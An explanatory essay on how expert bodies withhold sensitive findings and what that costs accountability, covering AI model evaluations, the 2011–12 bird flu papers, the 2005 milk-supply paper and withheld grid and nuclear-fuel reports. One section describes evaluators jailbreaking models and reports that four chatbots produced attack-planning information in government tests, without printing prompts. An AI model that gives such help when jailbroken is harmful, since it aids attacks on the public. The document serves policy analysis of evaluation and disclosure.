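# Secrecy in expert assessments: how sensitive findings are withheld and what it costs accountability

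## What expert bodies withhold and who is affected

An expert assessment is a report in which specialists judge a risk or a system for people who will rely on the judgement and mostly could not make it themselves. Governments commission assessments of dams, vaccines and pathogens, and technology companies commission or submit to assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of these reports contain findings that could help a reader do harm, so the specialists or the sponsor may withhold part of the report from the public. The sponsor is the agency or company that commissioned the work or granted the access it needed.

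Secrecy of this kind weakens accountability, because outsiders use assessments to hold somebody to account. The term is used loosely in political speech, but the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Under his definition, an actor, such as an official or an agency, has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treated openness as a precondition for accountability, because a forum cannot question conduct it knows nothing about. He did not think openness was enough, since a published document may never be scrutinised by any forum.

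Redaction means removing specific passages from a report before its release. The public version is either what remains or a shorter text written for release. Classification is a government's formal decision that only people with security clearance may see certain information. The American rules are in Executive Order 13526, which appears in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, it falls into a listed category (such as infrastructure vulnerabilities or weapons of mass destruction), and the official can identify or describe damage to national security that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. A private company cannot classify information, so it relies on redaction, on its contracts with evaluators, or on not publishing at all.

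The same order requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are secret. When only a small share of the document is secret, they should move that material to a separate addendum whenever practicable. A report can therefore be partly secret and partly public, and what readers lose depends on which part is withheld.

### A report on a water system, one deletion at a time

Suppose a state water regulator asks five engineers to examine a utility that runs eleven treatment plants, and the engineers deliver a one-page report. The report has six parts that the regulator could withhold.

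| Part | What the invented report contains |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | An outsider can change the chemical dose at a treatment plant without setting off an alarm. |
| Severity | Unsafe water could reach 90,000 people within six hours. The utility should repair the flaw within 30 days. |
| Systems affected | One model of dosing controller, in use at three of the eleven plants. |
| Method | The engineers got in through a maintenance contractor's remote account and sent a particular sequence of commands. |
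| Evidence | Logs of three attempts, two of which succeeded. |
| Existence | The regulator commissioned the report and received it on 1 March. |

Four people want to read the panel's assessment: a resident, the plants' operator, a state legislator, and a rival engineer who suspects the panel got it wrong. We assume for now that all four receive the same version.

If a panel withholds only its conclusion, a rival expert or a competent attacker can still work out from the logs what the panel must have found, though the rival can no longer hold the panel to a stated claim. Residents and legislators get a page of technical detail but can't tell whether the tests went well or badly, and the operator may have to pay someone to interpret it. Withholding the conclusion alone therefore gives little protection, and it most affects the readers with the least expertise.

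If the panel discloses the flaw but withholds its severity, the resident does not know whether to store water or ignore the news. The operator cannot rank this repair against others in the backlog. The legislator cannot tell whether the repair needs emergency money or can wait for next year's budget. The rival expert might know more than the panel does about how fast water moves through the pipes, but she cannot dispute the panel's six-hour estimate without seeing it.

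A cautious regulator would probably delete the name of the controller and the list of plants first, since an attacker could use them to find a target. Without those details, the operator must inspect all eleven plants instead of three. Residents near the three affected plants do not know to press for a repair, and residents near the other eight worry needlessly. The legislator cannot tell which manufacturer to summon, and the rival cannot buy the same controller to test it. Other utilities that own this controller may lose more than any of these four, because they do not know that the report concerns them.

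Deleting the method does the resident almost no direct harm. The operator can still shut off all remote access, at some expense, but he cannot check whether a repair has closed the route the engineers used. The legislator cannot tell whether the test resembled a real attack or whether, for example, the engineers started with a password that no outsider would have. The rival cannot repeat the test, which is the usual way for one engineer to show that another is wrong.

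Withholding evidence affects more people than specialists. If the operator had the panel's logs, he could compare them with his own and find out whether somebody has already used the flaw. The rival can't see the failed third attempt, perhaps her best argument that the attack is less reliable than the conclusion suggests. The legislator and the resident have to trust the panel without seeing its evidence.

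Lastly, the regulator might not admit that a report exists. All the other deletions leave a gap that somebody can point to. Without that gap, the resident does not know to ask, the legislator cannot call a hearing, the rival has no claim to test, and an operator who has not been told keeps running the plants as before. If the flaw is still there a year later, no one outside the regulator can ask why. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to refuse to confirm or deny that it holds certain records when their existence is itself classified.

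Publishers seldom treat all readers alike. The regulator would more likely choose restricted distribution, giving the full report only to a small group of vetted readers. This would undo the operator's losses but not the resident's or the rival's. It would undo the legislator's only if she were in the group. Publishers also delete more than one part at a time. In December 2026 the White House repeated the government's judgement that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The quoted judgement describes severity but includes no method, evidence or named system.

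### How evaluators test an AI system

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could enable serious harm, such as helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), for instance, described systems that can find unknown software vulnerabilities, write working code to exploit them and carry out complex operations with little human help. AI evaluators are organisations that test for such capabilities or review a developer's evidence about them.

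To test a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system), evaluators choose an ability to measure and assemble questions or tasks with known right answers. They fix the model's version and settings, run it through the set, and have people, a program or a second model mark the results. The score needs a margin of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network of government AI institutes from different countries, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Another model's score of 87 would not show that it was better. When evaluators are concerned about misuse, they also act as attackers. They may phrase the same request in hundreds of different ways, or try known tricks for getting past a model's refusals ("jailbreaks"), to see what a determined user could extract.

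Materials used to test AI models can themselves be dangerous. To find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, evaluators may need questions paired with detailed, correct answers about making weapons, and those answers would help a malicious reader even without AI. A record of successful jailbreaks shows readers how to misuse the tested model. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to withhold such material from the public and instead describe how they built and checked the question set, perhaps with made-up sample questions. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need to see a vulnerability in full to fix it.

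Evaluators also withhold some harmless questions, for a reason that does not apply to the water report. Published test questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then do well on the test because they were trained on its questions.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, withheld some details from a report it published in November 2026. For the report, *Artificial Intelligence*, investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In less than 12 hours each, all four produced information that could help someone plan an attack, two with explosives and two on the electrical grid. GAO published this finding, how serious it was and the names of the four products, but labeled the individual results A to D. Kevin Walsh of GAO said the agency had left out the prompts, the attack "recipes" and which chatbot matched which scenario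 for safety reasons, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

The losses are similar to those in the water report. A customer choosing among the four products cannot tell which of them suggested what. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is like a plant operator who has not been given the method. In a letter quoted in the Scripps News article *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, it asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and possibly strengthen its safeguards.

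Critics could still challenge the design of the tests because GAO had described it. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots gave any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, though it said measuring speed was outside its scope. IBTimes UK reported in *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* that OpenAI had also objected, arguing that GAO did not consistently separate what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators supplied or found elsewhere, but readers cannot settle that dispute without the full exchanges.

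The Trump administration has withheld much more about its own tests. An executive order of June 2026 called for a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their most capable models (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Campus Technology, in *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), conceded that detailed offensive tests could give attackers a roadmap, but pointed out that customers will not know which tests the government ran, what counted as a pass, or how the models compare.

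Even the existence of a review can stay secret. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it.

The tests could be protected with less secrecy than this. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compared the problem to American export controls. For decades the government has published the thresholds at which those controls apply, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without seeing the methods.

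### Danger, commercial interest and embarrassment

The risk in all these cases is usually called an "information hazard". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Blueprints and genetic sequences are obvious examples, but a general idea can be enough for a capable reader. A hint about where to look can also be enough, because an attacker has many options and gains from learning which are the most promising. On that view, even a severity rating without details reveals something. Clumsy concealment can too, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is worth pursuing.

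Bostrom's broad catalogue of information hazards includes three quite different reasons for deleting a passage. The passage might strengthen an enemy (an "enemy hazard"), give a competitor a firm's intellectual property, or embarrass somebody by revealing facts that damage their reputation. Calling a passage an information hazard therefore does not show whether the public, a company or an official would be harmed.

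Some reasons for withholding findings are stronger than others. Experts can weigh the danger of publishing against the benefits, and trade secrets may deserve some protection, but avoiding embarrassment is a very weak reason. Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition.

An outsider may not be able to tell why a finding was withheld. In the water regulator's case, attackers could use the redacted name of the controller to pick a target, and the manufacturer would lose sales if the name came out. The regulator might also have approved that controller two years ago. These could all be motives for the redaction, but the regulator needs to mention only the first. Most of the facts needed to test that explanation are redacted too, sometimes by the person they would embarrass.

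An official statement of reasons does little to show whether a deletion was honest. A classifying official must cite a category from the order, but "vulnerabilities of infrastructure" applies equally well to an honest deletion and a self-serving one. The order encourages people with authorised access to challenge classifications they think improper, but the resident has no such access.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the text of the White House's AI testing framework and related records. In October 2026 the administration declined to produce the key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government's index of withheld material lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. They include a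 seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", for which officials claimed three legal exemptions.

The index gives the document's title, date and length, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the pages would help a hacker or merely show how little the administration had settled. Semafor's opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* leaned towards the second explanation, but allowed that the government might reasonably want to keep private what it learned about offensive cyber capabilities.

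The US government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, stopped publishing its reports on AI systems in 2026, and in August Congress began to ask why. Critics quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* feared that a new arrangement, under which staff report informally to a White House office, could lead to findings being altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. A lack of resources could also explain the missing reports. The centre has lost staff, has no permanent director and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some of its work may also be too sensitive to publish. The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre, and the missing reports are consistent with any of these explanations.

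## How experts judge that a finding is too dangerous to publish

An expert body with nothing of its own to hide still has to decide whether a finding is too dangerous to publish. Journal editors who considered the problem after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 agreed in their *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) that some information carries too great a risk of use by terrorists to be published, but admitted that they could not capture it "with lists or definitions". They also wanted papers to contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work, because science depends on independent verification. These aims conflict whenever the details needed to check a result would also let an attacker use it.

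Without a rule, experts ask how much the finding would help an attacker, how much it would help defenders, whether the information is already available, and how soon somebody else would find it.

### Four questions about a finding

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a committee of outside experts that advises the US government on biological research open to misuse. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) supports unrestricted publication with two exceptions: information that somebody could directly misuse to pose a "significant and near-term risk" to public health and safety, and information whose misuse would be so grave that no benefit could justify the risk. The first exception does not cover a finding that needs years of further work before it could hurt anyone. The second leaves no room for weighing benefits, so a board that invokes it has to be very sure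 about the harm.

How much a finding helps an attacker depends partly on the kind of information it contains. Editors can delete hazardous data and still publish the general idea. But Bostrom points out that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to try to repeat it, and a redacted paper that reports a success still reveals that it can be done.

The risk also depends on the attacker's skill. A paper most helps people who could carry out a procedure but could not have devised it, because experts may not need the paper and novices may not be able to follow it. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, written for Congress in 2013, describes this danger and adds that there is no accepted way to calculate the probabilities involved. Analysts can reach different and equally valid conclusions from the same facts.

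How much publication helps defenders depends on who they are. If one manufacturer can repair a flaw, the experts can warn it privately. If the defenders are thousands of hospitals, laboratories and farms in many countries, a private warning is much harder to organise and much more likely to leak. Publication also helps when defenders know about a problem and do nothing, because it puts pressure on them to act.

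Publishing information that is already public can still be dangerous, although people who want to publish often cite its availability as a reason to go ahead. *Protecting Sensitive Information*, an article in favour of self-restraint, defines sensitive information as knowledge that terrorists could use and would find considerably harder, or impossible, to assemble themselves. That definition can cover a report made entirely of public facts, if they were hard to find and put together. The article's examples include risk assessments that identify critical vulnerabilities, as many expert assessments do. Bostrom adds that drawing attention to an idea can raise the risk even when the idea is already public.

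The last question is whether someone else is likely to find the withheld information independently. Secrecy delays this only briefly if the methods are ordinary and several groups are working on the problem. For example, in late 2011 two teams working independently both sought to publish ways of making bird flu more transmissible, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### An illustrative model of exposure

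A small model, using invented numbers for illustration only, shows how rediscovery and the speed of repair work against each other.

For a flaw that its owners can fix, "exposure" is the time during which an attacker knows about the flaw and the owners have not yet fixed it. If the experts publish, attackers learn of the flaw at once and the owners fix it in P years, so exposure is P years. If the experts keep it secret, the fix takes S years, which is usually longer than P because fewer people know that a repair is needed and no outsider is demanding one. In the meantime, attackers may rediscover the flaw at a rate of r per year. At a rate of 0.2, rediscovery takes five years on average.

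After t years of secrecy, the chance that an attacker has found the flaw is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up that chance over the whole wait of S years gives the expected exposure under secrecy:

S − (1 − e^(−rS)) / r

Secrecy is better when this figure is smaller than P. The table assumes that publication leads to a fix in one year (P = 1).

| Rediscovery rate (r) | Years to fix under secrecy (S) | Expected exposure under secrecy | Better choice |
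|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per year | 2 | 0.35 years | Secrecy |
| 0.2 per year | 5 | 1.84 years | Publication |
| 1 per year | 2 | 1.14 years | Publication |

Secrecy is worthwhile only if the secret repair takes less than about three and a half years at the lower rediscovery rate, or about 1.8 years at the higher one. A longer wait gives an attacker more time both to find the flaw and to use it, so expected exposure grows faster than the wait itself. With r at 0.2, doubling the wait from two years to four raises expected exposure from 0.35 years to 1.25. A body that keeps a flaw secret therefore has good reason to give the owners a deadline.

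The formula assumes that no attacker knows about the flaw at the start. If there is a 40% chance that one already does, publication becomes slightly better even in the first row of the table. Restricted distribution strengthens the case for withholding, because telling the people who do the repairs can bring S down towards P. But every added reader might leak the report, and a leak has the same effect as a rediscovery.

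The model has no measure of severity, so a year of exposure to a nuisance counts the same as a year of exposure to a pandemic. It treats one attacker who has secretly rediscovered a flaw as equal to all the attackers who would read about it in a journal. It leaves out the time an attacker needs to turn knowledge into an attack, a delay that favours publication if the repair is quick. It also assumes that anyone who rediscovers the flaw is hostile, though that person might be an engineer who reports it.

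The model also does not fit flaws that nobody can fix. Exposure to such a flaw never ends, whether or not the experts publish. Secrecy can only delay the start of exposure, by an average of 1/r years, and whether a five-year delay is worthwhile depends on what defenders could do in that time.

### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

H5N1 bird flu seldom infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) report reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Scientists did not know whether the virus could ever spread easily among mammals until 2011, when two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) showed that it could. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University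 of Wisconsin–Madison worked independently and used different methods. Each produced a modified virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The Congressional Research Service found that NIH realised only after the papers were submitted that it had paid for results with an obvious potential for misuse.

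The government asked the NSABB for advice. The board had 23 members from outside government, and AFP (2011) reported that they voted unanimously to recommend limits on what the journals printed. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the work and their safety precautions. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, accepted the advice and passed it to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it.

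Berns and Casadevall (2012) and 20 fellow board members defended the decision in *Science*. They granted that the discovery mattered, since such a virus might arise naturally and governments could now prepare for it. But they argued that governments needed only the warning to prepare, while instructions for making the virus might let some person, organisation or state cause a pandemic worse than that of 1918. They called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. Butler reports in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that the board also worried that full papers would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely.

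The best argument for the board's caution is that publication cannot be reversed. If the board was wrong in December, the journals could still print the details in the spring.

The advice depended on restricted distribution, however, because laboratories that track flu in birds and people wanted the details, and the government had not yet built a secure way to share them. NIH said the government was working on one for people with a legitimate need. Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, told AFP that any researcher with appropriate credentials would get access, and that this was "not like classified information". The editors of both journals agreed in principle to redact the papers if the government built such a channel, Butler reported. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* quoted a frustrated researcher, Steinbruner, whose group had studied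 a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need one.

In January 2012 the authors and other flu scientists began a 60-day pause in the most contentious experiments to allow time for discussion. NIH (2012) welcomed the pause and agreed to follow it. It eventually lasted a year.

WHO brought 22 people to Geneva that February to look for a solution. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security and tried to work out how restricted distribution would operate. Somebody would have to set the criteria for access, judge applicants from many countries, send out the material securely and keep it confidential afterwards. The participants agreed that no one could build such a system as quickly as public health laboratories needed the findings. According to the meeting's report, reprinted by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council,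 some participants also said that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what the editors had removed, because the methods were not new. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University, told Butler that many flu researchers had already seen the papers.

These remarks are the closest the case comes to evidence about rediscovery, and they suggest a high rate. Two teams had also reached similar results at about the same time, which suggests the same. But the participants were talking about skilled virologists, while the redaction was made because of hostile groups. They did not measure how long such a group would take.

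International politics made restricted distribution even harder. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries that supply flu samples are meant to share in the benefits of the research. The Congressional Research Service said some of those countries might see restricting the results as a breach of the agreement and send fewer samples. American export rules were another obstacle. They exempt fundamental research, but a project loses the exemption if its funding terms require a security review before publication, and foreign scientists may then need a licence to take part. HHS eventually abandoned restricted distribution of the two papers as infeasible. The Congressional Research Service thought enough money might overcome the difficulties, since the government already vetted scientists who wanted to handle certain dangerous pathogens.

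In December the board's members had voted for a compromise that would give flu laboratories the details but keep them from attackers. By March, without the channel, the board could only withhold the details from both groups or release them to both.

The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012. Its members read revised papers, questioned the authors, reviewed unpublished data on the virus in the wild, and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to release the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further scientific revision.

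According to the NSABB, the 12 members in the majority and the 6 in the minority disagreed about what Fouchier's paper showed. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the paper would not enable misuse in the near term. The minority thought the modified virus appeared to be as dangerous as its parent strain and that the paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They worried less about Kawaoka's work because he had used less virulent strains.

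The two groups also disagreed about the benefits. The majority believed that knowledge of specific mutations could improve surveillance and help officials choose vaccine strains. They also feared that other countries would think the United States was withholding information that could protect them. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve along other paths, so fixating on the laboratory mutations could distract the people doing surveillance. In any case, they argued, surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The questions helped organize the disagreement but did not resolve it. The eighteen experts had the same papers and the same briefing, and they split two to one.

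Outsiders could follow this argument because the board published the vote and the minority's reasons, but they could not check all of it because part of the new evidence was classified or otherwise non-public. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the board never said how much weight each factor had carried. One member, Michael Osterholm, did not trust the process. In a letter of 12 April, he criticised the agenda and the choice of speakers at the March meeting, as CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) reported. NIH had paid for both experiments, which gave his complaint some force. It denied slanting the meeting, according to *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* in CIDRAP News, which is published by the research centre Osterholm directs. The session was closed, so readers have little to go on besides the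 two letters.

The choice of judges could matter as much as the choice of speakers. Bostrom observes that scholars tend to believe their own field deserves support, which is a reason to include outsiders. Most of the people at the Geneva meeting were flu researchers. Bostrom also quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, an advocate of openness, on the opposite bias, which is that people whose standing comes from access to secrets tend to see publication as dangerous.

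HHS accepted the new advice, HealthDay's *U.S. gives green light to publish* (2012) reported. The full papers came out in *Nature* in May and *Science* in June, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*. The editors of *Nature* had commissioned their own assessment of risks and benefits, which favoured publication. They announced that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers. The editors of *Science* still wanted an international system for sharing such details with those who needed them. The whole board wanted one too, and expected that there would soon be other findings that some researchers and health officials should see but the public should not.

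In March 2012, the government directed agencies to look for dangerous projects among the research they were funding, so that the risk could be judged before there was a manuscript. NIH checked 785 projects that used the listed pathogens and toxins and classed ten as a concern, seven of them on influenza. Early review can miss dangerous results that nobody expected. The Congressional Research Service gave the example of a pest-control project from 2001, in which researchers studying fertility unexpectedly made a mousepox virus that overcame vaccination in mice.

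### The milk paper of 2005

Six years before the bird flu dispute, HHS had objected to a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University that modelled a terrorist attack on the American milk supply using botulinum toxin, a nerve poison. In some of their scenarios, hundreds of thousands of people fell ill or died. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was due to publish the paper in May 2005, but agreed to wait after HHS asked it to withdraw the article (FAS, 2005). *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reported that the journal published it at the end of June without substantive changes.

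Stewart Simonson, the HHS official responsible for public health emergencies, had called the paper "a road map for terrorists" in a letter quoted in HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*. He objected to its precise details about doses and weak points in the supply chain. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, responded in an editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (Alberts, 2005). His central claim, quoted in Fox News' *Terrorists May Target Milk Supply*, was that the article contained nothing important to a terrorist that was not already available on the internet.

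That claim meets only part of Simonson's objection. Wein and Liu had combined scattered facts into an analysis of where an attack would do most harm, and such an analysis can be useful even if every fact in it is public. This was Simonson's strongest point, and a list of websites could not rebut it.

The better argument for publication was that the milk industry could reduce the danger but needed pressure to do so. Wein proposed testing every milk truck for the toxin while its driver waited for the results of an already compulsory antibiotic test. He put the cost at about one cent per half-gallon, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). He told Check that he had seen "no perceptible move" by industry or government to take deliberate attacks on food seriously, and that publication lets the public press officials who are slow to act. In the model's terms, S was long because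 the people who could make the repair were not making it, and publication could shorten S.

Wein was defending his own paper, but he conceded that voluntary changes in the industry since September 2001 might have made his casualty estimates too high. That weakens the argument a little, because it would mean some companies had been improving their defences before he published.

Some scientists who read the paper thought HHS was wrong for another reason. FAS reported that they considered the paper's assumptions alarmist and unsupported, and wanted critics to rebut it rather than have the government suppress it. If they were right, secrecy could have left officials who had read the paper planning around inflated figures, with no outside expert able to correct them.

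The milk paper fits the exposure model much better than the bird flu papers. It described a flaw in a system with known owners and a cheap remedy, so it makes sense to ask how fast the owners would act with and without publicity. Nobody could repair H5N1, and publication could at most help laboratories watch for the virus and prepare vaccines. A misused virus would also spread across national borders. On severity alone, the case for secrecy was stronger for the bird flu papers in 2011 than for the milk paper in 2005.

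The two decisions were also made differently. The government had created the NSABB in March 2004, but the board had not yet met when the milk paper came into dispute, and the Academy, which publishes the journal, made the decision. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check that the episode showed the editors' 2003 statement was not enough and that journals needed real guidelines. Alberts suggested that the NSABB, which was due to meet for the first time that week, use the milk paper as a case study. By 2012 the board had guidelines and a written test, but its members were still divided over Fouchier's paper.

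HHS could not have enforced its view in either case. In 2005 Simonson's spokesman said Simonson respected the Academy's decision but disagreed with it. In 2012 the editors of *Nature* stressed that they were not bound by outside recommendations. HHS had funded the bird flu experiments, but that gave it no authority over the journals that published them.

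## What happens when the commissioning agency controls release

An agency that commissions an assessment has much more power over its publication than HHS had over the milk and bird flu papers. It can write a security review into the contract, and if it has classification authority, it can classify the finished report so that even the authors may not discuss it.

### From contract to release

The agency and the expert body sign a contract that sets the task and may require the experts to submit their text for a security review before publishing it. After outside peer review, the experts deliver their report to the agency, where officials decide whether any passage is classified or otherwise too sensitive to release. If the officials object, the two sides negotiate a public version. The experts cut or reword passages, and the agency reviews each new draft until they agree or give up. The agency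 then clears the whole report, a redacted version, or nothing.

Most of the delay comes after the experts have delivered their report on time, when the agency may have no deadline for releasing it. For example, in 2003 Congress ordered a study of spent nuclear fuel and asked for a classified report within six months, as well as an unclassified summary for the public, according to the National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006). The classified report arrived in July 2004 and the public one nine months later.

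The agency can approve a version for release at any time. The experts can propose deletions, ask for a new review or complain in public, but they cannot declassify their own work. Members of Congress can put pressure on the agency, and a court can sometimes order release under the disclosure laws. A leak can make the conclusions public without approval, but readers then get a journalist's summary instead of the analysis.

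### The electric grid report, 2007–2012

In autumn 2004 an 18-member committee began studying how terrorists might attack the American power grid. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had commissioned the study from the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academies, which are private nonprofits that advise the government under a congressional charter. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the committee, which included members from universities, utilities and state government.

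The committee found that the grid was inherently hard to defend. Transmission lines run for hundreds of miles, and many key facilities have no guards. Since competition began in the 1990s, companies had also used the network to move power between regions, which it was not designed to do. Many parts were therefore under heavy strain, and an attack on a few of them could cause failures elsewhere. In a summary issued with the report, the National Academies warned that a well-planned attack could black out large regions for weeks or months, and that hundreds or even thousands of people could die if it came during extreme heat or cold. Morgan thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the National Academies' *Electric Power Grid 'Inherently Vulnerable' to Terrorist Attacks* (2012).

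The committee worried most about high-voltage transformers. They are huge, often custom-built and difficult to move, and American companies had stopped making most of them, so a replacement could take months or years to arrive. The committee recommended designing and stockpiling smaller, less efficient transformers that utilities could install anywhere as temporary replacements. It also noted that private operators have no financial reason to buy as much security as the country needs, and it wanted DHS to plan how to cover the extra cost.

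The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) was written for the public from public sources, and the committee planned to release it by the end of 2007. Morgan explained in the preface that the members had stayed vague about some weak points and methods of attack to avoid giving terrorists a "cookbook". But the contract required a security review by the Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate, and the report did not come out until 14 November 2012.

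| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2007 to August 2008 | DHS and the academies discussed what the public could see. | About 10 months |
| August 2008 to August 2010 | DHS classified the entire report. The academies asked for the guidance behind that decision and did not get it. | 2 years |
| August 2010 to August 2012 | The academies formally requested a new review, and DHS eventually cleared all but several pages. | 2 years |
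| August to November 2012 | The academies prepared the report for release. | About 3 months |

An earlier formal request might have shortened the wait, though the second review took two years by itself.

DHS never gave the academies a reason they could respond to. Without the guidance, the committee could not tell which passages DHS objected to or offer to remove them. The members believed the report contained no restricted information. DHS ultimately restricted several pages to readers with a security clearance, so the review may have protected something sensitive, but the department took five years to separate those pages from the rest.

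The security argument for withholding the rest of the report is weak. A New York Times article quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Terrorist Attack on Power Grid Could Cause Broad Hardship, Report Says* (2012) said the grid's vulnerability "has long been obvious to independent engineers" and to the industry. DHS could have replied, as Simonson did about the milk paper, that an expert analysis can be dangerous even if every fact in it is public. But that argument would have applied almost as well in 2012 as in 2008, because the transformers were still hard to replace and the academies still described the grid as in urgent need of upgrading. If the analysis was safe to publish in 2012, DHS would have to explain what had made it too dangerous in 2008.

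The department's own rules had changed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Academy Report on Electric Grid Withheld for Five Years* (2012), an Obama administration review led DHS to revise 45 of its 74 classification guides and cancel 16 more. DHS reported on that review in July 2012 and cleared the grid report in August. The dates do not prove a connection, but they fit the idea that officials had been following overly broad rules rather than trying to hide the findings.

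In a foreword, the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Engineering, Ralph Cicerone and Charles Vest, regretted the report's long delay. They accepted that some security information has to stay secret, but argued that openness was also needed to speed up the development and use of better technology. More than 90% of the grid is privately owned and regulated by the states, so DHS could not make most of the repairs itself. The presidents expected the report to be very useful to utilities and to state and local governments, which had no access to it for five years.

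DHS had the report throughout the delay, and Cicerone and Vest said it had already helped the department focus its research on a temporary transformer, which DHS later tested with the power industry. Work on one repair therefore began while the report was secret, but most of the people responsible for the other repairs had not seen its warning. Some of them knew about the weaknesses anyway, so the harm from the delay is hard to measure.

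The academies acknowledged the report's age when they published it, but their presidents called its key findings "highly relevant" and cited large blackouts in the American Southwest in 2011 and India in 2012. To address changes since 2007, the academies planned a workshop for early 2013 on the security, reliability and efficiency of the grid.

The cybersecurity findings had become the most outdated. The committee had thought that hackers alone were unlikely to cause long blackouts, though they could make a physical attack much worse. Nextgov's *Power grid hackers are of greater concern than influential report indicates* (2012) reported that DHS officials had said in November 2012 that the risk of hackers severely disrupting the electricity supply had risen since 2007. It also argued that the committee's judgement was wrong even in 2007. If Nextgov was right, classification hid a mistake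 from outside experts for five years while DHS was using the report to set priorities.

### The spent-fuel report, 2004–2005

Unlike the grid report, which mostly criticised an industry, the academies' study of spent nuclear fuel judged the agency that was paying for it. In late 2003 Congress directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, to commission the study. The Commission supported the work with a grant, which the National Research Council recorded at the front of the public version.

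Used reactor fuel is hot and intensely radioactive, so operators keep it in deep pools of water for several years. They can then move it to dry casks, massive sealed containers cooled by air. The committee concluded that terrorists could successfully attack a pool, though it would be difficult. If the pool lost its water, the zirconium metal around the fuel could catch fire, and a spreading fire could release large amounts of radioactive material. Operators could reduce that risk by rearranging the fuel in the pool and installing water sprays that would still work in a badly damaged building.

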